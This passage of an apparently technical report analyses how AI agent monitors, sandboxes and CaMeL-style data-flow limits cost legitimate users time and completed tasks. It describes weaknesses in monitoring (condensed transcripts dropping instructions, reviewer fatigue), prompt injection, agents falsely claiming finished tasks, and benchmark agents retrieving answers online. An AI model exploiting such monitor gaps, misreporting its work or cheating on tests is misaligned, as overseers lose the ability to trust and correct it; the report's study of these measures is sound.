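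One flag can also affect the rest of a run. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Text that triggered the filter can trigger it again if it is still in the conversation. If step 20 of an unattended 500-step run were flagged, the weaker model would do the last 480 steps. The flag rate per step would be only 0.2%, although the flag changed 96% of the run.

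Auto mode uses a separate probe to check outside text for prompt injections, which are instructions that someone has planted in a web page or file to redirect the agent. When the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text and lets the agent continue. Such a false alarm probably disrupts a run much less than a blocked action or a change of model.

### Waiting for the monitor

A monitor that can prevent an action has to finish its check before the action starts. If each check took two seconds, an agent that ran 50 checked commands would wait an extra 100 seconds. An agent that mostly reads and edits project files would wait much less, since those actions skip the classifier.

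Whether auto mode slows work down depends on what the developer used before. It adds delay and wrongly blocks some actions compared with no checks, but it saves time compared with manual approval. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

Reviewing actions after they run avoids the delay, and a false alarm doesn't interrupt the run. But a review can't restore a database that the agent has already deleted, so this method suits actions that people can undo. Claude Code uses both methods for subagents, the helper agents it gives parts of a task. The classifier checks each action a subagent takes, then reviews the full history when the subagent finishes. If this final review finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning to the subagent's results but doesn't discard them.

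Long runs also make each check more expensive. The monitor needs to know what has happened so far, so it has to process the transcript again at every step. If each step adds s tokens and the monitor rereads everything, it processes

s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens over the run. With 200 tokens per step, that comes to 255,000 tokens for 50 steps and 25 million for 500. The run is ten times as long, but the monitor reads 98 times as much. Providers can cut the price by storing and reusing work on text they have already processed, and Anthropic sends its classifier only part of the transcript.

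A shortened transcript can weaken the monitor, however. Claude Code condenses long conversations, and Anthropic warns that this may remove an early instruction, such as "don't push", that the classifier would otherwise have enforced. A conversation can also become too long for the classifier to process, and Claude Code may then deny a network request for that reason alone. Short benchmark tasks would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

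In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the classifier's tokens and planned to do the same for its other customers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

### Rare misconduct and human review

When dangerous actions are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is accurate. Let π be the share of actions that are dangerous, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and p its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

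πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)p).

Suppose a company's agents perform a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 83 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 13 would be real. If 1% of actions were dangerous, the same monitor would raise 8,300 real alarms and 990 false ones. The ratio of real to false alarms on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to the ratio in ordinary use.

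*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from widely used monitors were for safe runs. Unsafe runs tend to be much more common in research datasets than in real traffic, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher in a product. Anthropic used a model to regrade real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some of the other flagged sessions involved lesser harm or harm that the user had requested, so they weren't all false alarms.

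If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, the company's 1,000 false alarms take 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 21 people. Review can take less time if the false alarms are clustered in a few runs. If the million actions belong to 2,000 runs and all the false alarms come from 100 of them, staff can review each of those 100 runs once, which takes 50 hours at half an hour per run.

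A company can also review only the most suspicious cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this for a different fault, in which agents claim to have finished a task when they haven't. With the same amount of human review, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language model judge did.

Reviewers also become less reliable as requests accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. But if the same decline occurs among people who review alarms, a monitor with many false alarms will make them more likely to dismiss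 real ones.

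## Sandboxes: slowdown by type of operation

A sandbox mostly slows an agent's run down, whereas a monitor can stop it. The slowdown depends on the operation. Code in a sandbox usually does arithmetic at full speed, but opening a file can take hundreds of times as long as it would outside. The next section covers tasks that fail because a sandbox denies them access to something.

### How sandboxes isolate code

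A program can do arithmetic by itself, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, send data or start another program. It requests these operations through system calls. The kernel controls the whole machine, so malicious code that exploits a flaw in how the kernel handles a system call may gain control of the machine.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. It shares the machine's kernel with every other container. Sharing the kernel makes a container fast, because system calls go to the kernel in the usual way, but also gives an attacker a large target. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) lists more than 300 system calls in that target.

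gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program with few powers. It intercepts each system call and handles the call itself if it can. A separate helper, the Gofer, opens files on the host machine, and the Sentry has its own networking code. In the version that Young and colleagues tested, the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls and needed only 55 of the host's own calls to do so. Code that breaks out into the Sentry can therefore still do very little to the host.

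Firecracker creates small virtual machines, or microVMs, each with its own kernel and separated from the rest of the computer by the processor's hardware. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent sandbox that uses Firecracker because it offers the strongest isolation among options that start quickly enough to give every job its own machine. Firecracker emulates only a few devices and boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Most system calls inside a microVM go to its own kernel instead of the host's, so the delays come mainly from starting up and from moving data through the virtual disk and network. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that microVMs also use more memory and start more slowly than containers.

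However, a virtual machine doesn't have to boot from scratch. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service for training agents. It reports that a system that restores microVMs from a saved state had one ready in 0.08 seconds, while three container systems took between 1.45 and 2.46 seconds. The microVM was smaller than the containers, which may account for part of the difference. Amazon still runs its own sandboxes as containers with a shared kernel. Giving each sandbox its own microVM would require either direct access to the hardware or nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another).

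### Adding up the slowdown

In 2019, Young and colleagues measured how much longer common operations took in gVisor than in an ordinary container. For memory allocation, the baseline was instead a system without a container.

| Operation | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|
| Simple system call | 2.2 |
| Allocating memory | 2.5 |
| Downloading a large file | 2.8 |
| Importing a Python module from the host's files | usually 2–4 |
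| Reading small files | 11 |
| Opening and closing a file inside the sandbox | 12 |
| Opening and closing a file on the host | 216 |

To find the effect on a whole job, let fᵢ be the share of the job's original running time that it spends on operation i, and sᵢ the factor by which that operation slows down. The added time, as a fraction of the original, is

added time = Σ fᵢ (sᵢ − 1).

If system calls take 2.2 times as long, a job that spends 1% of its time on them takes 1.2% longer, and one that spends 40% takes 48% longer. The overall slowdown is a weighted average, like the cost formula for blocked requests, but weighted by share of time instead of share of traffic.

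Even a job that spends 0.1% of its time opening files on the host would take 21.5% longer in gVisor (0.001 × 215). Opening and closing one of these files took 518 microseconds in gVisor and 2.4 in a container, so gVisor would add about a hundredth of a second to a script that opens 20 files and about five seconds to a program that opens 10,000.

"System call" is itself too broad a category. Young and colleagues wrote three versions of a call that returns the time of day. The call took 0.29 microseconds in a container. In gVisor's faster mode, it took 0.63 microseconds if the Sentry handled it alone, 5.96 if the Sentry had to call the host, and 45.5 if it needed the Gofer. The factor of 2.2 comes from the first version and would badly underestimate the slowdown of the other two.

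The formula assumes that the job does one thing at a time. If a program downloads a file while it computes something else, the download can slow down without delaying the result.

### gVisor since 2019

The 2019 figures are now mainly of historical interest, because gVisor's developers have since rebuilt the slowest parts. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) announced a faster way of intercepting system calls on machines without hardware virtualization, which was to replace ptrace as the default that September. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (gVisor, 2023) reported a more direct route to the host's files. A test that only checked a file's status ran more than twice as fast, but realistic workloads took only 12% less time. The formula would give this 12% saving if file operations made up about 24% of the original running time and each became exactly twice as fast.

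gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no added time for pure computation or for reading and writing memory, but system calls, small network requests and file operations are slower. Redis, a database that answers very small requests over a network, slows down a lot on the smallest requests and less on larger ones. Most of the guide's tests still use ptrace, so its charts probably overstate the slowdown on a current installation.

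Bogomolov compares four workloads by how much they depend on system calls. Video encoding makes few. Training machine-learning models on a CPU makes more, because it has to fetch data, but it still spends most of its time computing. Compiling software reads and writes many files, so it depends heavily on system calls, as does Redis. A coding agent might do several of these in a single run.

The best production figures come from the Chinese payments company Ant. gVisor's *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021) reports that 70% of the company's applications lost less than 1% of their performance and another 25% lost less than 3%. An intercepted system call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for a normal one. The extra 730 nanoseconds per call would add 0.7% to a program's running time at 10,000 calls a second and about 15% at 200,000. Most of Ant's applications made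 fewer than 200,000 calls a second, and given their small slowdowns, many probably made far fewer.

More recent tests on an undated personal blog, *a tour of the gvisor front*, show that the range is still wide with Systrap. Computing a digital fingerprint of a file took 1.41 times as long as without gVisor. The slowdown factor was 5.79 for Nginx, a web server, and between 10.6 and 12.4 for the smallest Redis request. These are one person's measurements on one machine and deserve some caution, but the slowdowns are in the order one would expect from both Bogomolov and the guide.

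### How an agent divides its time

An agent alternates between waiting for a language model and running tools. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, outside the developer's sandbox, so the sandbox can slow only the tools and the environment setup.

*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) timed three kinds of agent, all using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on seven benchmarks. The study ran the tools in containers and recorded the share of each task's time spent on local tools. The last column applies the formula to a hypothetical sandbox in which tools take 50% longer.

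| Agent's work | Time spent running local tools | Added time if tools take 50% longer |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 10.5% | 5% |
| Writing and fixing code | 39% | 20% |
| Answering questions from a document collection | 62% | 31% |

Web search takes a long time, but almost half of that time is spent waiting for outside web services. A sandbox would therefore not necessarily make a slow task much slower.

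A flat 50% slowdown is unrealistic, since a sandbox slows some tools more than others. The question-answering agent searches an index in memory, which gVisor barely affects, so it might slow down the least even though it spends the largest share of its time on tools. Coding agents write to disk a lot and would probably slow down more.

The share of time spent running tools also differs greatly between coding tasks. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on repair tasks from real software projects, 111 times with one model and 33 times with another. Waiting for the model took 40–45% of the total time, starting the environment 31–48%, and running tools 13–24%. Excluding start-up, the share for tools ranged from 0% to 86% across tasks. If tools took 50% longer to run, task time excluding start-up would therefore increase by 0% to 43%.

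The large share for start-up means each task spent minutes getting ready. Most of that time went on adjusting file ownership in container images (packaged copies of the software a task needs), which averaged 3.5 gigabytes. This step was peculiar to the container software that Zheng and colleagues used. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues had a sandbox ready in a median of 4.1 seconds if the machine already held the image and 17.4 seconds if it had to download it. Neither delay has much to do with security. In the 2019 tests, creating and removing a container took 1.01 seconds without gVisor and 1.12 seconds with it, so the stronger isolation added only about a tenth of a second. A developer who attributed the whole start-up time to stronger isolation would greatly overestimate how much it slows tasks.

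### A strong sandbox on real agent tasks

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) measured whole tasks with and without a much stricter sandbox. The sandbox, also called Airlock, puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervising software in another, and the hardware protects each from the other and from the host. The agent, OpenClaw with the model GPT-6.1 Sol, did each of 12 tasks six times in each setting. "Local time" here means all time except that spent waiting for the model and remote services.

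| Tasks that mostly use | Change in local time | Change in whole task | Change per local tool call | Average steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | +8% | −4% | 0% | 8.7 and 7.7 |
| Memory and processor | +33% | +11% | +20% | 10.3 and 10.5 |
| Network | +57% | +9% | +39% | 11.2 and 13.3 |
| All | +33% | +7% | +23% | 10.1 and 10.5 |

Local time made up 18% of the average task before Airlock, so the formula predicts a loss of 6% (0.18 × 0.33). The actual loss was 7%. The difference comes from small changes in time spent on the model and remote tools, which Airlock probably didn't cause.

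The disk tasks finished sooner in the stricter sandbox because the agent happened to take fewer steps. On the network tasks it took more steps, which exaggerated the slowdown. An agent solves the same problem differently each time, and with only six attempts at each task, this variation can easily hide the effect of a sandbox, so the figures per tool call are more reliable.

A faster model would make Airlock's slowdown more noticeable. The sandbox added 5.2 seconds of local time to an average task of 85.7 seconds. If the model had answered in half the time, those 5.2 seconds would have added 10% instead of 6%.

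Airlock can also keep a log that the agent can't alter, and the delay from this depends even more strongly on the operation. Each new secure network connection waits 259 milliseconds for its log entry. The average task made 14.6 such connections, which added 3.8 seconds. File operations don't wait for the log, and recording all 236,000 file requests in one run took only 0.16 seconds.

### Three products, one sandbox

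For a chat assistant that occasionally runs a few lines of code, the sandboxing tool itself hardly affects response time. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) found that starting a shell command and collecting its output took 3–7 milliseconds, compared with 1–10 seconds for a call to the model. Even if a sandbox made the shell command step ten times slower, it would add at most 63 milliseconds. *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that running healthcare agents in gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence became 20–40% slower, but this didn't noticeably delay the agents' answers.

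Start-up time matters more for such an assistant. If an answer takes ten seconds and creating a container first takes two, the user waits 20% longer. The developer can avoid this delay by keeping containers ready, though these use memory. For a coding agent that works for an hour in one container, the same two seconds would add less than 0.1%.

Slow file operations affect a coding agent more because it runs test suites. In Zheng and colleagues' study, tests took up 73% of the time spent on shell commands with one model and 45% with the other. Suppose an agent spends 35% of its time on tests. If a fifth of that time goes on importing Python modules, and imports take three times as long in the sandbox, the agent's tasks take 14% longer (0.35 × 0.2 × 2). If the tests only do calculations, the slowdown is close to zero. Young and colleagues also found that imports were 40–70% faster when the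 modules were in gVisor's internal storage instead of on the host, and sometimes faster than in an ordinary container. The developer can therefore reduce the slowdown without weakening the isolation.

The third product is a reinforcement learning run, in which a model repeatedly attempts the same kinds of task and the developer trains it on how well each attempt went. Every attempt at a coding task needs its own environment. Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, and one unit of DeepSeek's system creates about 3 million a day.

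Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split the time that the environment adds to an attempt into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of actions:

time = creation + readiness + Σ (time for each action) + coordination.

The comparison covered single containers, a hosted sandbox service, containers managed by Kubernetes, and full virtual machines. For a trivial command, the slowest took up to 110 times as long as the fastest to start and become usable. When the task included copying a code repository, making a correction and running tests, the gap between the virtual machine and the hosted sandbox shrank to a factor of 1.9. Excluding the model's time, an attempt with 150 actions took 42.5 seconds on the slowest system and 23.4 seconds on the fastest. Over a million attempts, the difference adds up to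 5,316 hours of machine time.

Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes. The 5,316-hour difference between the slowest and fastest systems is also small compared with the time sandboxes spend waiting for the model. In the Airlock tests, the model took about 6.5 seconds per step. At that speed, a million attempts of 150 steps would occupy sandboxes for roughly 280,000 hours, and the difference would be about 2% of that. Training systems generate text at other speeds, but at Amazon, too, waiting for the model took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime.

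Delays that look trivial for one action can add up over many. Yan and colleagues timed a command that does nothing in three container-based systems. It took 2.0 milliseconds in Amazon's system, 14.3 in another and 203.5 in the third. Over 150 commands, the totals are 0.3, 2.1 and 30.5 seconds. The difference comes from the software that passes on the commands, so testing system calls inside the sandbox would not detect it.

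It is also hard to tell how much a slow sandbox delays training, because other attempts continue in the meantime. Yan and colleagues traced which delays held up training. Waiting for a sandbox to attempt a task in took at most 0.9% of the time, while waiting for a fresh one to grade the result in took 4.5–6.8%. Keeping grading sandboxes ready cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but the runs reserved 2.46 times as much processor time for sandboxes, and the researchers could not show that training became steadily faster.

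For large training runs, the main drawback of stronger isolation may be that it uses more memory. Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek report that about 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processing power they request, so thousands can share a computer. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one machine, but only 800 microVMs. Containers and microVMs do different work there, so the microVMs may not explain all of this fourfold difference. Even so, sandboxes cost little compared with the specialised chips that run the model. Amazon's sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as those chips, so doubling sandbox spending would add at most 4% of chip spending.

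### The Meltdown patches of 2018

Computer operators faced the same forecasting problem in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown, a processor flaw that let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. Linux developers responded with kernel page-table isolation (KPTI). Page tables are the maps a processor uses to find data in memory. Before KPTI, a program's map included the kernel's memory, marked as off limits. KPTI removed almost all of the kernel's memory from that map, so the processor had to switch maps at every system call and switch back afterwards.

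Each switch takes a little time. On many machines, it also made the processor discard its record of recently used addresses and look them up again. This second delay grew with the program's working set, the memory it uses frequently.

Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, measured both effects with a small test program that could vary its rate of system calls and its working set. Gregg (2018), in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, found losses from 1% to more than 800%. The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018) gives Gregg's rule of thumb, a loss of about 2% at 50,000 system calls per second on each processor. That works out at 0.4 microseconds per call, so for a program with a small working set,

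loss ≈ system calls per second per processor × 0.4 microseconds.

At 10,000 calls a second, this gives 0.4%, in line with Gregg's estimate of under 0.5% for many Netflix services. Gregg's rate is the sum of system calls and context switches per second. A context switch is when the processor moves from one task to another.

The simple rule is inaccurate when the working set is large. It predicts a 0.2% slowdown for a program with 5,000 calls a second. With 100 megabytes in frequent use, Gregg measured about 2.1% on the older versions of Linux then in wide use. A newer version that could keep the record of addresses (PCID) reduced this to 0.5%, and storing memory in larger blocks turned the slowdown into a 3% gain. Operators needed to know their working set and Linux version as well as their rate of system calls.

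Gregg then compared estimates from the test program with measurements of other software:

| Test | System calls per second per processor | Estimated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL database, 8 processors | 75,000 | about 4% | 5% |
| The same workload, 64 processors | 75,000 | about 4% | 3% |
| Stress test of another application | 210,000, plus 27,000 context switches | under 12% | 25% |

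The worst estimate was less than half the measured slowdown. Gregg traced the whole 25% to address lookups and guessed that the application was more sensitive to them than the test program was. He said that other tests and Netflix's own rollout of the patches matched the estimates about as well as the MySQL results did, but he didn't publish the production figures. Netflix expected to lose between 0.1% and 6% on its cloud systems, and less than 2% after adjustments. These estimates could separate the services that the patches would barely affect from those that needed attention, but a heavily loaded application still needed a direct test.

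Published averages helped operators much less. *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019) reports that KPTI slowed tests of individual kernel operations by 22% on average. Datadog's *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* shows that the patches raised total processor use by less than one percentage point on average across the computers Datadog monitors for its customers. The first figure describes programs that do little except call the kernel, and the second describes the mix of programs that Datadog's customers run.

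Even knowing the type of software was not always enough to predict the slowdown. MariaDB's *MyISAM and KPTI* describes a severe slowdown when the database scanned tables in its older MyISAM format. With the same data in the Aria format, which has its own memory cache, the longest scan took 6.34 seconds without the KPTI patch and 6.30 seconds with it.

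## Limits on an agent's data and network access: tasks lost by domain

Limits on what an agent can read, where it can send data or which websites it can reach make some tasks impossible, whereas a slow sandbox only delays the agent. An average can hide this difference, because a 5% loss could mean that every task takes 5% longer, which few users would notice, or that one task in twenty is impossible.

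### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design from Google DeepMind, limits what a prompt injection in an email or web page can make an agent do. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. From the descriptions in *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

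1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables, and the privileged model never sees their contents.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes could spoil the summary but couldn't send an email.
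4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's rules and allows or denies the call.

Labels carry over to anything the agent derives from the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for a text z based on documents x and y:

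readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A strict policy would stop the agent from sending the summary to Dan, even if the user had a good reason to send it.

The program can contain branches. The data can determine which branch the agent takes but can't add one, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains. The agent can therefore carry out "If the notes mention a deadline, put it in my calendar" but not "Do whatever the notes ask", because the privileged model would have to write the steps without knowing what the notes ask for.

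### AgentDojo by domain

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated domains: workspace (email, calendar and files), travel, banking and Slack. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's original results as 2.8 times the token use and a drop of several points in completed tasks.

A detailed breakdown by domain is available for FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables, but it plans one step at a time and can look inside a variable if it has to. After that, its rules block most actions that have consequences. CaMeL's losses in each domain could therefore differ from these, which come from tests with GPT-4o and no attacks:

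| Domain | Tasks | Completed by an ordinary agent | Completed with FIDES | Points lost | Tasks that depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 75.0% | 59.0% | 16.0 | 5% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 41.0% | 29.0 | 10% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 52.5% | 46.3 | 44% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 47.6% | 45.7 | 43% |
| **All, weighted by tasks** | 97 | 81.9% | 51.7% | 30.1 | 21% |

The last column largely explains the losses. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the emails, files and web pages contain data d. Costa and colleagues call the task data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

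⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅.

Forwarding the three latest emails is data-independent because the agent takes the same steps whatever the emails contain. But many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Under the security rules, this is indistinguishable from a prompt injection, so most of the banking failures are intentional. The classification in *AutoDojo* (2026) fits this pattern, with 13 of the 20 travel tasks fully specified, compared with 4 of the 16 banking tasks and none of the 21 Slack tasks.

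Travel lost 29 points although only 10% of its tasks depend on the data. Costa and colleagues attribute the loss to GPT-4o's difficulty in using variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model. A better model can recover this kind of loss, but it can't complete a task that the rules forbid.

The best design also depends on the domain. Costa and colleagues applied the same rules to an ordinary agent that doesn't hide text in variables. Its completion rate fell to 20% on Slack tasks but was 73% on travel tasks, where the rules allow most of the tools even after the agent has read untrusted text. FIDES did 8 points better than this agent on average across the four domains but 32 points worse on travel, so a travel company that chose by the average would pick the agent that completes fewer of its tasks.

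Given the losses in the table, an office assistant whose tasks are 90% workspace and 10% banking would lose 19 points, and a banking assistant would lose 46.

### Tasks that change as the agent works

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo overstates how well designs like CaMeL perform, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. (Costa and colleagues count about 20, using a broader definition of data dependence.) The benchmark in *AgentDyn* has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first.

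Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. With CaMeL, all three completed none. Li and colleagues deliberately excluded the tasks that CaMeL handles well, so this result is no more typical of real work than the small loss on AgentDojo. If a product includes both kinds of task, its loss will depend mainly on the share of tasks that need replanning.

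Newer models reduce the loss on less extreme tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 AssetOpsBench tasks, in which a main agent delegates questions about industrial equipment to four specialised agents. With CaMeL on each agent, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost only 13.4 points on average, so the other three must have lost about 27.

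Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In some harder-to-notice failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The main agent's program then continued with the wrong data.

CaMeL also needs better tool documentation than an ordinary agent. The privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output without having seen an example, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a description of the output format to every tool. If a developer skips this one-time step, the agent will fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to security.

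Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking seem even less suited to a fixed plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to them by having the planner write many branches in advance, for example for a cookie notice that may or may not appear. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without CaMeL, and the share it still solved varied greatly by application:

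| Application | Tasks still solved with CaMeL |
|---|---|
| VS Code (programming) | 11 of 12 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 7 of 8 |
| Chrome | 8 of 14 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 4 of 13 |
| VLC (video player) | 0 of 4 |
| **All ten categories** | 62 of 109 |

A task counts as solved here if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the total was 31 of 109, or 28%, which is closer to what a user would experience. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL, since the ordinary agent probably wouldn't solve all 109 again either.

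On computer tasks, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, and a version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES version used more because it sends the whole history back to the planner at every step, whereas CaMeL plans once.

### Coding agents without the internet

A developer may restrict a coding agent's internet access so that it can't leak private code or download malicious software. The number of tasks this rules out depends on what the agent already has on its machine.

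Agents rarely need the internet to edit a repository in a prepared environment. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), agents fix software projects in a sandbox where the only outside connection is to the language model. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, so the closed network can have lowered its score by at most 0.6 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lowest-scoring of the seven systems listed, solved 94.9%.

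Tasks that involve installing software are more vulnerable. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The reference solutions for 36 tasks (40%) download something, so a complete network block would break them, though an agent might find another way to do the tasks. The researchers instead allowed 205 websites that programmers commonly use, including GitHub and the main Python package index. The network limit alone then made only one task impossible, because it needed a file available only from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. For every other blocked download, the agents could get an equivalent from an allowed site.

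The strictest setting combined this list with read-only system folders and no administrator rights. Six more tasks became impossible because their instructions require changes to protected folders.

| Effect of the strictest setting on the task | Tasks | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| Only an adapted solution works | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% |
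| No permitted solution exists | 7 | not reported | 0% |

The 2-point fall in the first row could be due to chance. If both measured falls are accurate, a team with 90% of its tasks in the first row and 10% in the second would lose 3.4 points, and a team with the opposite mix would lose 14.4.

Removing administrator rights probably caused more of the lost tasks than the network limit did. With the internet still open, removing those rights lowered success on the 82 possible tasks from 72.5% to 66.9%. Adding all the other limits lowered it only to 65.1%.

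The limits also made successful runs more expensive. In one task, 31 of 36 attempts to download a statistics package from its usual source failed, and the agents tried one site after another until they found an allowed copy. In another, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 84% of runs with or without the limits, but the median cost rose 2.9-fold, mostly because the model had to build tools it would normally have installed. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell 7.1 points and its running cost rose 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell 18.3 points and its running cost rose 21%. A developer who compared only success rates would miss most of the limits' effect on Grok.

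It is harder to measure what an agent loses when it can't look up current documentation. Benchmark makers often close the network because agents use it to find the answers. In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, 31% of runs retrieved the original change behind the task. *GameLogicBench* (2026) compared open and closed networks, and four of five configurations scored higher with the network open. But all four had retrieved the original source code, so the difference overstates how much honest work depends on the internet. A team that uses a library newer than its model's training data may still lose a lot if the agent can't look up the library's documentation.

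A list of allowed sites gives less protection than a closed network. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that any outside connection can leak data the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted connections led Anthropic to revise its designs.

### Fewer permission prompts

Limiting an agent's access can save time for someone working alongside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. The user specifies which folders and network hosts the agent can access, so Claude Code needs to ask for permission less often (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic reported that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

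That figure comes from the company's own staff, and it counts prompts rather than time or finished work. Suppose a session without the sandbox has 50 prompts and each takes ten seconds to answer. An 84% cut removes 42 of them and saves seven minutes. If one session in twenty needs a blocked site and loses an hour, the average loss is three minutes, so the user gains four minutes per session. An agent that runs overnight with full permissions has no prompts to remove, so with the same sandbox it loses an average of three minutes per session.

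The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so it would remove fewer approval prompts for an agent that mostly works through connected services. Users of auto mode also have fewer prompts left to remove than users had in 2025, because a classifier approves most actions.

Kolluri and colleagues make a similar point about designs like CaMeL and FIDES. Researchers usually compare these designs with an agent that can do anything without asking, but many real agents ask for approval before any action with consequences. They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. On AgentDojo, basic tracking of where data came from reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

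Approvals can also allow tasks that the rules would otherwise block. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy, and the agent can then do all ten. This works only if somebody is there to answer, so an unattended agent, for which k is zero, would be unable to do any of them.

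## What the cases share, and when an average is good enough

Each of these safety measures inconveniences most legitimate users slightly and some of them severely. The measures differ in which feature of the traffic determines which users are affected most, and in how the usual average obscures this uneven effect.

| Safety measure | Type of cost | Traffic feature that drives it | Unit to count | Main fault of the usual average |
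|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on Fable 5 | Weaker answers, refusals | Share of biology, chemistry and security work | Task, separately for each profession | Wrong weights; for AI developers, a hidden minority |
| Refusal training | Refusals, thinner answers | Language, and resemblance to harmful requests | Request, scored for usefulness | Wrong weights |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Computing, delay | Share of text escalated | Token for computing, answer for delay | Wrong weights; for delay, a hidden minority |
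| Monitors on agents | Interrupted runs, staff time | Number of checked actions in a run | Run | Wrong unit |
| Sandboxes | Slower runs | Share of time spent on files and system calls | Time per finished task | Wrong weights |
| Limits on data and network access | Impossible tasks | Share of tasks that depend on what the agent reads, or need something blocked | Finished task | Wrong weights |

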